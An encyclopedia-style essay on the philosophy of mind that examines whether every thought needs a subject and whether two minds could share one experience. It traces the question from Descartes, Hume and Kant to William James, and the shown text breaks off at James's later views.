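# Whether thoughts need a thinker, and whether two minds can share one

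## What it means to say that a thought has an owner

In the philosophy of mind, the subject of a thought or experience, also called its owner or bearer, is whatever thinks the thought or undergoes the experience. Many philosophers hold that every thought has a subject, that no thought has more than one, and that no thought could have belonged to a different subject. Others reject some or all of these claims, and a few think that a mind is just a collection of experiences with no further thing that has them.

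Philosophers have used the three claims to argue from the existence of thinking to the existence of a thinker, and to attack theories that describe minds without a thinker. They have also used the claims to deny that the parts of a mind, or computers and their parts, could be conscious.

### Contents, episodes and types

The word "thought" is ambiguous, and the dispute concerns only one of its meanings. Suppose Ann and Ben both think that lemons are sour. In one sense they think the same thought: what Ann thinks is just what Ben thinks, and she could have picked it up from him over lunch. Philosophers call a thought in this sense a content, and nobody in the dispute denies that any number of people can think one content. But there is also Ann's thinking of it, an episode that began when she saw the fruit bowl and stopped when the telephone rang. Whether a thought needs a thinker, and whether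 two people could have one between them, are questions about episodes. (The vocabulary can mislead here. The German logician Gottlob Frege, who gave two of the claims their best-known wording in 1918, kept "thought" for the content and wrote of "ideas" when he meant what goes on in a single mind.)

Philosophers distinguish a kind of episode from its instances by borrowing the distinction between types and tokens that C. S. Peirce drew for words in 1906. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* introduces it with a note to a daughter that contains "remember" once and "homework" three times. The note has two word types and four tokens, which are the particular inscriptions on the paper. Pain is likewise a type, with many instances in each of many people. Ann's headache at noon is a token, or one dated occurrence, and the three claims are about tokens.

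Functionalism is an influential view about what makes a token mental state the type of state it is. It holds that the type depends on the state's causal role, not on what the state is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple version for pain. Pain is the state that tends to result from bodily injury, to make the creature anxious, to make it believe that its body is damaged and want the state to end, and, if no stronger desire interferes, to cause wincing or moaning. A creature made of silicon would be in pain if it had a state that played this role. This version of functionalism is a theory of types, so we can use it to work out whether Ben is in pain, but we would need further premises to work out whether his pain might have been Ann's.

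### One taste or two

If Ann and Ben each bite into a slice of lemon at noon, and the taste is exactly the same for both, they have one type of experience. Are there one or two tokens of that type?

A perfect match between Ann's tasting and Ben's does not settle whether they are one tasting or two. "The same" can mean exactly alike, which philosophers call qualitative identity, or one thing rather than two, which they call numerical identity. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity*, two poodles are closer to qualitative identity than a poodle and a Great Dane, but each poodle is numerically identical only with itself. By Leibniz's Law, if x is numerically identical to y, everything true of x is true of y. The reverse principle, that things alike in all their qualities are one thing, is much less secure. Philosophers still argue over whether a universe could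 contain only two indistinguishable spheres. Ann's and Ben's tastings feel exactly alike, so they are qualitatively identical in the sense that matters here, but they may still be numerically distinct.

In an ordinary case, we can use Leibniz's Law to show fairly easily that there are two tastings. Without Ann's slice of lemon, her tasting would never have started, but Ben's would have gone ahead, so something is true of hers that is not true of his. This argument depends on the tastings having separate causes. It would fail if a surgeon had joined their brains so that one slice of lemon and one patch of neural activity served them both. Many people would still insist that there were two tastings, but they would need a principle about ownership to justify that claim.

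### The three claims

Write H(s, e) for "subject s has token e". The claims are these:

- **Ownership claim.** Every token thought or experience has at least one subject: for every e there is some s such that H(s, e).
- **No-sharing claim.** Every token has at most one subject: for every e, if H(s, e) and H(t, e), then s = t.
- **No-transfer claim.** A token could not have belonged to a subject other than its actual one: for every e and every s, if H(s, e) is false, then H(s, e) could not have been true.

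Those who accept the ownership and no-sharing claims usually take them to hold necessarily, not just for the minds that happen to exist. The question of "transfer" is whether the very tasting that Ann had at noon could have been Ben's from the start, not whether she could have handed it over to him later.

The difference between "at least one" and "at most one" is easy to miss because people express both by calling experience private. Márton and Tőzsér (2016) distinguish the two senses in *Physicalism and the Privacy of Conscious Experience*. In the "at least one" sense, an experience is private because it needs an owner in order to exist, which they point out leaves room for several subjects of the very same experience. In the "at most one" sense, it is private because only one subject can have it, so Juliette and Mary cannot feel each other's pain. Márton and Tőzsér regard this second kind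 of privacy as the more important part of common sense, and argue that it is incompatible with physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Their definition of the "at least one" sense also says that the experience could not exist without the particular subject who has it, which is a stronger claim than that it must have some owner.

The no-sharing claim implies that Ann and Ben have two tastings at noon, however closely the tastings match and however the surgeon has wired the brains. If there were a single tasting e, with H(Ann, e) and H(Ben, e), the claim would imply that Ann is Ben, which she is not. They could share one tasting only if the no-sharing claim were false and some token had both of them as its subjects. Everything true of Ann's tasting, down to the instant it faded, would then be true of Ben's. The ownership claim doesn't settle how many tastings there are, since it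 holds whether Ann and Ben have one each or share one.

### How the claims come apart

A handshake cannot take place without someone who shakes hands, and it always has two participants. The handshake between Ann and Ben also plausibly could not have been a handshake between two other people. Suppose a token pain were like this: it belongs to both of a pair of twins and could not have belonged to anyone else. The ownership claim and the no-transfer claim would be true of that pain, but the no-sharing claim would be false.

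A library book on loan fits the opposite pattern, since only one borrower has it but somebody else could have borrowed it instead. If experiences were like that, each would have exactly one subject, but Ann's tasting might have been Ben's, so only the no-transfer claim would be false. A pain that belonged to nobody, and could not have belonged to anybody, would be a counterexample only to the ownership claim. It would be consistent with the claim that an experience has at most one subject, because it would have none.

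The word "must" can make the ownership claim seem to imply the no-transfer claim. "Every experience must have a subject" can mean that no experience could exist without some subject or other, which logicians call necessity *de dicto*. It can also mean that each experience has a particular subject it could not have lacked, which is necessity *de re*. The distinction also applies outside the philosophy of mind. Madden (2024), in *Personal Identity and the Self*, observes that a flash of lightning needs charged particles and a difference in electrical potential, but need not depend on any particular object to be the flash it is. Zemach (1975), in *Strawson's transcendental deduction*, accuses P. F. Strawson, the best-known modern defender of owners, of confusing the two kinds of necessity. Whether or not that charge is fair, an argument that experiences need a subject does not by itself show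 that any experience could belong only to the person who has it.

Together, though, the three claims tie Ann's tasting to Ann, if all of them are true and the ownership claim is necessarily true. The ownership claim implies that somebody has the tasting in any possible situation in which it exists. The no-transfer claim implies that whoever has it there is someone who actually has it, and the no-sharing claim implies that only Ann actually has it. So Ann has that tasting in every possible situation in which it exists.

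Philosophers call a relation of this kind internal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) sets out the main definitions of the term. On G. E. Moore's definition, which is the one that fits here, a relation is internal if, whenever x bears it to y, x could not exist without bearing it to y. If you could not have come from other parents, then your relation to your parents is internal in Moore's sense. David Lewis used the word for relations that depend only on the intrinsic natures of the things related, such as being the same shape. Ownership would not be internal in Lewis's sense. If Ben were an exact duplicate of Ann, the two would have the same intrinsic nature, but on the no-sharing claim her tasting would still be hers and not his.

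Moore's definition is one-sided, which suits the case. Ann's tasting could not have existed without Ann, but Ann could have existed without it, for example if she had eaten a pear instead. Taylor (2019), in *The relation between subjects and their conscious experiences*, treats both points as data for a theory to explain. Taylor's example is also the taste of lemon. If you had tasted lemon in my place, your experience might have been just like mine, but it would not have been the one I in fact had, and I would still have existed. Taylor bases these judgements on how people ordinarily tell experiences and subjects apart, and concedes that these habits are fallible and that a good enough theory could overrule them.

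### What having an experience amounts to

When a subject "has" an experience in the strict sense, for which Madden reserves the word "bearer", the experience is related to the subject as a grin is to whatever grins. Lewis Carroll's Cheshire Cat vanishes and leaves its grin behind, which is absurd because a grin is by its nature the grin of some particular grinner. One can picture the experience as an event the subject undergoes, or as a way the subject is for a while, like a dent in a car door. On either picture, the experience could not exist apart from its bearer.

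One could also reasonably speak of ownership in looser senses. Ann feels her aches and itches inside one particular body, and what she sees and tastes depends causally on that body's eyes and tongue. Her tasting also has causal links to her other experiences, and not to Ben's. None of these relations supplies a bearer, because the experience might have lacked any of them. Madden, for example, can conceive of having the same visual experiences through a radio link to another body's eyes. The no-transfer claim therefore looks false for causal ownership, though it follows more or less from the definition of ownership by a bearer. The remaining question is whether experiences have bearers at all. A defender of the no-ownership theory, on which experiences do not by their nature belong to a subject, can agree that Ann's tasting depends on Ann's tongue.

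Grammar does not settle that question. The phrase "Ann's tasting" contains Ann's name, and the fact that Ann tasted lemon at noon could not have been a fact about Ben. But the experience may be different from the fact. In Madden's comparison, the fact that this pile of laundry contains socks depends on the pile, but the socks could exist without it.

A bearer need not be mysterious or even mental. Márton and Tőzsér report Michael Tye and Ronald de Sousa's point that a woman's laughter and her walk belong to her as necessarily as her fears do, and that the falling of a stone belongs to the stone. If so, the ownership claim may be true simply because experiences happen to something. This would not show that the something is a soul or a self rather than an animal or a brain.

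People often defend the no-sharing claim by saying that only Ann can feel her pain. Márton and Tőzsér explain it as private access: others can find out about the pain, but not in the way she can. They add that this access is not a relation between two independent things, because the pain cannot exist without her having access to it. On that reading, "only Ann can feel it" means nearly the same as "only Ann can have it." But if access means a special way of knowing, access and ownership can be separated. Suppose a device let Ben know of Ann's pain as immediately as she does, without hurting him. Her access would no longer be private, but the pain would still have one subject. Madden also mentions evidence that some experiences are not accessible to reflection at all. Such an experience could be Ann's even if she had no special way of knowing about it.

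The feeling of ownership is a separate matter. Some philosophers hold that a person having an ordinary experience is aware of it as her own, even when she is not reflecting on it. *Against an Epistemic Argument for Mineness* calls this "mineness". Whether Ann's tasting has mineness depends on what it is like for her. She could be the bearer of a taste without having this feeling. She could also have the feeling even if the taste had no bearer because, as Madden notes, she might be sensing only the body in which her sensations seem to occur, or the causal ties between this experience and the rest of her mind.

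## Whether thinking proves a thinker, from Descartes to Kant

The best-known argument from thinking to a thinker comes from René Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). Descartes supposes that a powerful deceiver has misled him about everything, so that there is no earth or sky and he has no senses or body. He can still be sure of one thing, that he exists, because nobody can deceive him unless he does. "I am, I exist" is therefore true every time he says or thinks it.

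He then asks what this "I" is, and goes through the activities he used to credit to himself. He could not eat or walk without a body, or perceive without sense organs. Only thinking is left, so he concludes that he is, strictly speaking, "only a thinking thing". He counts doubting, understanding, willing and imagining as thinking, and also seeming to perceive, because even if he is dreaming he certainly seems to see light and feel heat. The argument therefore applies to Ann's tasting of the lemon as much as to her thought that lemons are sour.

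### From thinking to a thing that thinks

Philosophers call this argument the cogito, after the Latin for "I think". If its starting point is "I think", the thinker is already in the premise. If its starting point is only that thinking is going on, Descartes needs something more to reach a thinker. He supplied it when he answered his critics: no act or property can exist without a substance for it to belong to. With that principle added, the argument runs:

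1. Thinking is going on.
2. Thinking is an act or property.
3. Every act or property belongs to some substance.
4. So some substance is thinking.

Steps 2 and 3 together imply the ownership claim for thinking, so on this reading the cogito applies that claim and can't be evidence for it. The argument also doesn't show that a single thing does all the thinking. Descartes considers it too obvious to need support that the "I" who doubts is the "I" who understands and desires. But the principle implies only that each act has a subject, not that two acts have the same one. It also leaves open whether two subjects could share an act, and whether the act could have been someone else's.

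In *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies* (Jonathan Bennett's modernised edition, 2006), Thomas Hobbes agrees with Descartes that we cannot conceive of thinking without a thinker, just as we cannot conceive of jumping without a jumper. He objects when Descartes adds that the thinker is a mind or an intellect. He suggests that one might as well argue, "I am walking, therefore I am a walk." Because a thing is distinct from what it does, he argues, the thing that thinks may be a body. He then says that it must be one, because we can understand the subject of an act only as something material.

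Descartes replied that he had not assumed the thinker was immaterial, and had left the matter open until the Sixth Meditation. The Second Meditation supports him, since he admits there that the bodily things he is pretending not to believe in may turn out to be the self he knows, and says he cannot yet settle the question. He also points out that Hobbes's stronger conclusion doesn't follow, because a subject has to be a substance but a substance need not be a body. I think each is right that the other claims too much. If acts need subjects, thinking has a subject, but that doesn't tell us what sort of thing the subject is.

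The critics in *Objections VI and Replies* suggested, more radically, that Descartes might be merely moving, not thinking, and might himself be nothing but bodily motion. This would replace the thinking thing with an activity. However, a motion is ordinarily the motion of something, so if thinking were a motion in the brain, it would still have a bearer, but a bodily one rather than the immaterial mind Descartes argued for.

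### Lichtenberg's "it thinks"

In a notebook of the 1790s, the German physicist and aphorist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg complained that even "I think" claims too much. He thought we know only that our sensations, representations and thoughts exist. We should say "it thinks", he wrote, just as we say "es blitzt" (literally "it lightnings"), the everyday German way to report lightning (quoted in Mengaldo 2017). The "es" refers to nothing, like the "it" in "it is raining". Lichtenberg added that assuming or postulating the "I" is a practical necessity.

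If Lichtenberg is right that introspection reveals thoughts but no thinker, then introspection alone can't establish that thoughts have thinkers, let alone that the thinker is a soul that lasts from one day to the next. But it doesn't follow that a thought could occur without happening to anything. Someone who says "es blitzt" leaves out the charged particles without denying that the flash requires them. Lichtenberg's remark is therefore an objection to claims about what we know. To defeat the ownership claim, he would need a separate reason to think that unowned thoughts are possible.

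Descartes could even start from "it thinks" and infer that something thinks, using the principle that every act has a subject. He could then move from "something" to "I" by using "I" to mean only whatever is thinking this thought. That step would be safe, but it would not establish that he has a past, is French, or is the person who lit the stove this morning. Lichtenberg's complaint is fair if "I" is supposed to imply any of that.

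Lichtenberg's own wording also shows how hard it is to leave owners out. He says that we know the existence of *our* sensations ("unserer Empfindungen"). The "our" may be just idiom, but if we delete it, the claim becomes that sensations exist, and Lichtenberg knew of his own toothaches in a way that he did not know of his neighbour's. An impersonal report of the evidence must still distinguish the two. It might do this by mentioning a body, or a relation among the sensations, so the distinction does not bring back the soul. But "it thinks" is an incomplete description of what anyone knows.

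### Hume's argument that a perception could exist alone

Half a century before Lichtenberg's remark, David Hume had offered the separate reason that it lacks. The argument is in *Of the immateriality of the soul*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). "Perception" is Hume's word for anything that is present to the mind, whether a pain, a colour or a thought. In steps:

1. Things that are different are distinguishable.
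2. Things that are distinguishable are separable by the imagination.
3. Our perceptions are different from one another and from everything else in the universe.
4. So we can clearly conceive of any perception as existing separately from everything else.
5. Whatever we can clearly conceive of as existing in a certain manner could exist in that manner.
6. So any perception could exist separately, and needs nothing else to support it.

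If the argument works, Ann's tasting could have existed in a universe that contained no Ann and no other experience. Hume concludes only that this is possible, so the ownership claim could still be true of all actual minds. But most defenders intend the claim as a necessary truth, which his conclusion contradicts. His conclusion also removes any guarantee that Ann's tasting could only have been hers, because it could have existed without her.

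Hume was answering philosophers who define a substance as something that can exist by itself. He replies that every perception fits this definition, so it does not distinguish a soul from its perceptions. He adds that since a perception needs no support, we have no idea of "inhesion", the relation perceptions are supposed to have to the soul they belong to. He therefore dismisses the question that divided Hobbes and Descartes, whether perceptions inhere in a material or an immaterial substance.

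A defender of owners should resist the third step. We can distinguish a dent from a car door, and talk about one without the other, but no dent could exist without something dented. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume holds that a body and its shape are not really different, distinguishable, or separable. We only seem to distinguish them, because we compare the body with other things it resembles. So he can say that the dent is no counterexample. But then he needs an argument that a perception is really different from its perceiver, and is not related to her as a dent is to a door. Step 3 assumes that Descartes was wrong when he told Hobbes that he was distinct from his own thought only as a thing is distinct from a mode or property that it has.

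The fourth step has a separate problem. I can imagine the taste of lemon without imagining anybody who tastes it, but that may only mean that I have left the taster out, as a sketch of a grin may leave out the ears. To support Hume's conclusion, I would have to imagine a taste *that nobody has*, and it is not obvious how that would differ from imagining a taste without imagining a taster.

Hobbes and Hume both rely on what we can conceive, but they reach opposite conclusions. In *Clarke, Collins and Compounds*, Attfield (1977) argues against Hume that thoughts cannot exist without a thinker, because we cannot identify a thinking, or tell it from others, unless we can pick out something whose thinking it is. It may be true that we always pick out Ann's headache by first picking out Ann, but that is a fact about how we refer to headaches, and it does not by itself show what a headache needs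 in order to exist.

### The mind as a bundle

In the following section of the *Treatise*, reprinted in *Excerpts on the Self from Hume's A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume looks for the self and fails to find it. He says every real idea derives from an impression, meaning an original sensation or feeling. An idea of a lasting self would need an impression that stayed the same throughout life, but pains, pleasures, griefs and joys come and go. When he looks inward, he finds only perceptions, such as heat, cold, love or hatred. He concludes, in the classic statement of the bundle theory, that people are "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions", which succeed one another very quickly. He compares the mind to a theatre where perceptions appear, but warns against the comparison because there is no stage, only the successive perceptions.

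In a summary of his own book, Hume wrote that perceptions "compose the mind, not belong to it". On this view, the statement that Ann has a taste of lemon is true because a certain collection of perceptions includes that taste. Hume thought we believe in something more than the collection because thinking of one unchanging object feels almost the same as following a series of closely related ones. We mistake the series for a single thing, then invent a soul or substance to justify the mistake.

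Hume's failed search for the self is weaker evidence than his separability argument. It counts against anyone who claims to observe the self, but Descartes had told Hobbes that we never know a substance immediately, only through its being the subject of certain acts. If the self has perceptions and is not itself one of them, we should expect a search to find only perceptions. Hume and Descartes also roughly agree about dreamless sleep. Hume says that when sound sleep removes his perceptions he may truly be said not to exist, and Descartes had allowed that he might cease to exist if he wholly ceased to think.

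Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, thought the bundle theory absurd. If there can be thoughts without a thinker, he wrote in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), there can be treason without a traitor and laws without a legislator. If Hume meant that the ideas are themselves the traitor, Reid asked whether ideas can make promises to one another and be punished for breaking them. In a later book he stated his own view, that he is something that thinks and feels, rather than thought or feeling itself, and that this something stays the same while the thoughts change.

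Reid's examples show how deeply the demand for a subject is built into the way we talk, but Hume can reply that the bundle committed the treason, even though no single idea in it did. He compared the mind to a republic, and a republic can break a treaty although no one citizen or article of its constitution broke it. Reid admitted that he could not prove that there can be no sensation without something that senses, and he thought it nearly as absurd to attempt the proof as to deny the conclusion. Like Descartes, he was asserting the ownership claim as a first principle.

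Hume's own doubts were more damaging. In the *Appendix* published with the last volume of the *Treatise* in 1740, he says he has found no very considerable mistake in the earlier volumes "except on one article", personal identity. He admits that his hopes vanish when he tries to explain what unites our successive perceptions in our thought or consciousness. He names two principles that he can neither reconcile nor give up: that all our distinct perceptions are distinct existences, and that the mind never perceives any real connection among distinct existences. He says there would be no difficulty if perceptions inhered in something simple, or if we perceived a real connection among them.

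The two principles do not contradict each other, and scholars disagree about what was bothering Hume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) suggests that he may have been troubled by how strongly consciousness appears to be more than a bundle of independent perceptions. On another reading, the problem was what determines which bundle a perception belongs to. In the *Treatise*, Hume relies on resemblance and causation to hold a mind together. But Ann's taste of lemon resembles Ben's more closely than it resembles the sound of her telephone. Causation is not much more help, because Hume explains it in terms of regular succession and causes being next to their effects. If Ann and Ben each taste lemon and then each think of sugar, both thoughts regularly follow both tastes, so regular succession does not settle which taste caused which thought. Ann's taste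 cannot be next to her thought either, because Hume holds that tastes and thoughts have no location.

A philosopher who believes that perceptions have owners can sort them into Ann's and Ben's, though this may only restate what needed explaining. A bundle theorist has to sort them by a relation that doesn't mention Ann or Ben. In the Appendix, Hume still holds that the composition of perceptions forms the self, so he had not gone back to believing in a soul, but he had no account of how the perceptions are composed.

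### Could the parts of a thought be in different things?

Some philosophers hoped to learn what the owner of a thought is like from the way the parts of the thought are united. When Ann hears a noise and feels a pain, she is conscious of both together. Descartes argued in the Sixth Meditation that he could distinguish no parts in himself as a thinking thing, and that since everything material has parts, the mind is not material. In his *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine built so that it thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged in proportion until a person could walk into it as into a mill. Inside, the visitor would find only parts pushing other parts, and nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that we must look for perception in a simple substance, one without parts, and not in a machine.

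The mill does not quite support that conclusion. A visitor who saw only the wheels might not realise that the mill was making flour unless someone had told him how grinding produces it. Leibniz would reply that flour is just ground grain, so the visitor could work this out from the motions, whereas no motion of parts pushing one another would explain a perception. This is a serious point about mechanical explanation, but it is equally hard to say how a thing without parts has perceptions, and Leibniz simply posits that it does. He needs an argument about division to rule out compounds in particular.

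Samuel Clarke, a clergyman and defender of Newton's physics, had tried to provide one. In 1706 he wrote against Henry Dodwell, who denied that the soul is naturally immortal, and the freethinker Anthony Collins replied to Clarke. Attfield reports that the exchange lasted until 1708, filled more than 400 pages and went through six editions. He reconstructs Clarke's argument as follows. All matter is divisible, at least by God, so every material thing is a compound. The qualities of a compound are the sum or resultant of qualities of the same sort in its parts, as the weight of a horse and cart is the horse's weight plus the cart's. So if a brain were conscious, its consciousness would have to result from something very like consciousness in its parts. But a person is not made up of many little thinkers, and nothing else in the parts of a brain resembles consciousness, so what thinks is not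 material.

Collins attacked the premise about compounds. A round body is not round because its parts are round, and no part of a musical instrument has a share of the power to produce harmony. Likewise, a system of matter might be conscious although none of its parts were. He thought consciousness was a kind of motion that could result from other kinds of motion in the parts. Clarke answered that these examples did not refute his premise. An arc is not a circle, but it has a shape, and the same formula describes them both. Harmony is only motion in the instrument and sound in the listener's mind. In each case, he argued, the quality of the whole is of the same general sort as the qualities of the parts, but consciousness is not of the same general sort as motion.

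Attfield judges that Collins's case looks weak, given how much he had conceded. Rozemond (2009) notes in *Can Matter Think?* that many thinkers of the period simply assumed that consciousness could not emerge from the material qualities of parts, and that this correspondence is unusual for arguing about it in detail. According to *The Achilles Argument and the Nature of Matter in the Clarke-Collins Correspondence* (2008), both men held that a body lacks the unity Clarke demanded, because it consists of actually distinct parts. Uzgalis observes that later discoveries about molecules, cells and organs underline how many properties depend on organisation. These discoveries favour Collins by undermining Clarke's premise as a general law of nature, but they do not show that organisation can produce consciousness. A biologist can explain how an organ works in terms of structure and motion, and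 Clarke objected that consciousness is neither.

Collins's best reply was that the soul, as Clarke conceived it, fails Clarke's own test. Clarke believed that whatever exists must be somewhere, and he seems to have thought the soul was extended. If so, God could divide it, and by Clarke's reasoning it could not think. Clarke said that the soul might be extended and yet impossible to pull apart, like space, but then God might have made some matter like that too.

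Hume also turned his opponents' reasoning against them. He granted that it is absurd to ask whether a passion is a yard long or a thought sits on the left or right side of a body. But he said that the perception of a table has length, breadth and parts, and asked how a soul without parts could have it. This retort assumes that a perception of something long is itself long. That looks doubtful once we distinguish an episode from its content, since Ann can think about a mile without having a mile-long thought.

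### Kant on the words of a verse

Immanuel Kant gave the argument from division its most careful statement in the first edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), in order to refute it. It is the second of his "Paralogisms", fallacious arguments that philosophers use to draw conclusions about the soul from the bare fact of thinking. He called it the Achilles of such arguments, meaning the mightiest. His example is a line of verse, and William James later wrote a version with twelve men who know one word each. Filled out a little, it runs:

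1. Suppose that something with parts thinks a thought made up of several ideas, such as the thought of a whole verse.
2. Then each part of the thing has a part of the thought, and only all the parts together have the whole of it.
3. But if several beings each think one word of a verse, their separate thoughts do not make up a thought of the verse.
4. So the thing supposed in step 1 does not think the verse after all.
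5. So whatever thinks a thought made up of several ideas has no parts.

Putting the whole verse in a single part doesn't avoid the argument at step 2, because that part would then be the thinker. If it had parts of its own, the argument would apply to it too.

The third step is plausible. If Ann thinks "lemons", Ben thinks "are" and a third person thinks "sour", nobody has thereby thought that lemons are sour. But this example shows only that dividing the words among several people is not enough to produce a thought of the whole. The three might still produce one if they were related in some further way. Similarly, eight people do not become a rowing crew just because each owns an oar, but they can become one by rowing together.

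Kant's diagnosis is similar. He says the argument depends on the principle that many ideas can form one thought only if they are contained in a subject that is absolutely one. This principle isn't true by definition, because the unity of a thought made up of many ideas is collective. As far as the concepts go, that unity could come from several substances acting together, just as the motion of a body is the combined motion of all its parts. Experience can't establish the principle either, because it is supposed to hold necessarily and experience doesn't teach us what is necessary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Kant's view, a system of components achieving unified consciousness would be no more mysterious than something simple achieving it.

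Kant also explains why the principle is so tempting. I can represent a thinking being only by putting myself in its place. When I do, I think of the whole verse as what *I* think, and I cannot think of this "I" as shared out among several beings, one per word. So the demand for unity comes from the way I have to represent any thinker. The word "I" represents nothing complex, but only because it has no descriptive content. It stands for something that thinks, which Kant calls "x", and we know x only through the thoughts we attribute to it. We therefore cannot infer that x has no parts from the fact that "I" represents nothing complex.

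The unity of the "I think" is formal in this sense. To think the verse at all, I must assign its words to one subject, so something like the ownership claim survives. But I can't infer anything from this unity about the subject's nature, not even that it is a single substance. Kant came close to Hobbes here, allowing that the thing that appears to our outer senses as an extended body might, in itself, be what thinks. Modern philosophers who argue that conscious subjects have no parts therefore need a premise that Kant thought nobody could supply.

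## James and Frege on why no two minds have the same state

Kant thought that we can learn nothing about what a thinker is made of from the unity of a thought. The American psychologist and philosopher William James agreed and explained thinking without a soul, but he still held that no two minds have a thought in common. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James starts from the fact that thinking of some sort goes on. He would have liked to say "it thinks", as we say "it rains", but he didn't think English allowed it.

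James soon stops writing about thoughts impersonally. In a lecture room, he says, there are many thoughts, and each belongs only with certain others. Ann's thoughts belong with her other thoughts, not with Ben's. Thoughts in different minds do not fuse, even if they occur at the same time, or close together, or are exactly alike. He writes that "absolute insulation, irreducible pluralism, is the law." The elementary fact for psychology therefore seems to him to be "*my* thought, every thought being owned".

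James is more cautious about the ownership claim than this makes him sound. He says we cannot find out whether the room also contains a thought that is nobody's, because we have no experience of such thoughts. He has no similar doubts about insulation, which covers both the no-sharing claim and private access, since no thought "even comes into direct sight" of a thought in another mind. But his evidence is that the minds we have come across have always been separate. Those minds all had separate brains, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if a surgeon joined two brains.

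James concluded that the barrier between minds can also run within one body, separating two selves. By a personal mind he means whatever fits that name, which may be only a series of thoughts in which later ones remember and adopt earlier ones. He says only that thoughts *tend* to belong to such a mind, and his reason for the qualification is patients like Lucie, whom the French psychologist Pierre Janet studied. While Lucie talked to someone else, her hand, which had no feeling, wrote answers to questions that Janet whispered. According to the answers, someone other than Lucie heard him. That someone accepted the name Adrienne and reported pinches that Lucie did not feel.

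### Why a hundred feelings do not make one more

James argued separately that feelings in different minds could not combine into a larger one. He was arguing against the "mind-stuff" theory, which he found in evolutionary writers such as Herbert Spencer. They could not see how consciousness might suddenly appear in a world of atoms, so they supposed that every atom had a speck of feeling from the start and that the specks added up to minds.

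Spencer thought that musical tones proved that feelings can combine. We hear taps separately at up to about sixteen a second, but at faster rates we hear one continuous tone. He inferred that many small feelings had fused. James replied that the fusing might take place in the nerves, before there was any feeling, so that a single feeling corresponded to one massive process in the brain. He admitted that no experiment decided between the two explanations, but he pointed out that cutting the pathways between the hearing centre and the rest of a man's cortex cuts off the words he hears from his other ideas. If feelings could combine by themselves, cutting nerve tissue shouldn't stop them.

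He regarded the logical objection as more serious. Take a hundred feelings, he said, shuffle them, and pack them as closely as you like. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. A feeling is exactly what it feels like to have it.
2. Each of the hundred is "ignorant of what the other feelings are and mean", so none of them feels like an awareness of the whole group.
3. So an awareness of the whole group is not any one of the hundred.
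4. It is one feeling and they are a hundred, so it is not all of them together either.
5. So it is a hundred-and-first feeling.

The hundred feelings might cause the extra one by some law of nature, but it would not consist of them. James's other illustration is his version of Kant's verse. Suppose that twelve men each have in mind one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely they stand and however hard each concentrates on his word, neither any one of them nor the group is conscious of the whole sentence. Believers in the soul had used this sort of case to argue that the separate ideas must act on something further, the soul. James concluded only that the thought of a whole sentence is a single state with no thoughts as parts, which may arise directly from the condition of the whole brain. So his view requires the thought to be simple but allows the thinker to have as many parts as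 a brain has.

Step 4 is the weak point. A wall is one thing and its bricks are many, but we don't usually think the wall is an additional object caused by the bricks. James anticipated this objection and denied that there are walls in the sense the objection requires. He says water is just the old atoms in new positions, with new effects on our skin and on other things, and a statue is a unity only for someone looking at it. That is a lot to deny, and anyone who believes that atoms really do make up statues can reject his general ban on combination. They will then want to know why feelings in particular can't combine.

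James's answer has to come from step 1. Suppose that Ann's taste of lemon also belonged to a larger mind that included hers. The larger mind would have the taste along with other experiences that Ann lacks. If a feeling is exactly what it feels like, and the taste feels different alongside those experiences, then Ann and the larger mind have different feelings. This gives James some reason to deny that a mind could share an experience with one of its parts. He has less reason to deny that Ann and Ben could share one after the surgeon has joined their brains, since the taste might feel exactly the same to both.

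### An experience with two heirs

By 1905 James had a theory that required two minds to be able to share an experience. He held that the world consists of "pure experience", which is neither mental nor physical in itself but counts as one or the other according to the experiences it goes with. (Moller, in *"The Many and the One" and the Problem of Two Minds Perceiving the Same Thing*, warns against treating this as a single basic stuff, since pure experience is endlessly varied.) A pen is physical insofar as it holds ink and marks paper. The same item is a percept in Ann's mind insofar as it comes and goes with her eye movements and she later remembers it. If it is also Ben's percept, both minds contain the same item.

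"How Two Minds Can Know One Thing", a chapter of James's *Essays in Radical Empiricism*, first sets out an objection that James would have made when he was younger. A fact of consciousness exists only as someone feels it. If two minds shared one, it would have to feel like part of my mind and, at the same time, like part of yours and not mine, which seems impossible unless it splits in two.

James avoids the problem by saying that an experience belongs to nobody when it occurs. It becomes Ann's when a later experience looks back on it, finds it "warm", and claims it as "mine". The warmth is a group of feelings, such as interest and the feeling of using one's eyes, that accompanied the pen at the time and now return. James had already used this account in the *Principles* to explain how a person continues from one moment to the next. For the pen to belong to a second mind, he only has to add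 a later experience in Ben's stream that claims it in the same way. The two claims don't interfere with each other or change the original, which can belong to both minds "just as one undivided estate is owned by several heirs."

This removes the contradiction, because if "mine" and "yours" describe what later experiences do with an earlier one, the earlier one no longer has to feel both ways at once. But the account works less well for pains than for the pen. James says that the original experience "is not aware of itself, it simply is", and that awareness of it needs a second experience. Yet a toothache seems to hurt someone immediately, before anybody looks back on it. If Ann died the instant she tasted the lemon, nobody would ever claim the taste, so on this account it would never have been hers.

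James shows that two minds could own one experience if there were only one to own, but he does not say how to tell that there is only one. When Ann and Ben both remember a pen, we can check that there was only one, for example by looking in the drawer. When they both remember a pain, we still need to know what makes it one pain that both claim rather than two pains that were exactly alike. James also admits that we can't begin to understand how experiences come about at all.

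### James gives up the logic of identity

Even in 1905 James did not allow one mind to contain another. He said that a much wider consciousness might inherit his present thought millions of years later and carry on its knowledge and purposes, but the two would still be "numerically discrete facts". He gave up this last restriction in the Oxford lectures that became *A Pluralistic Universe* (1909).

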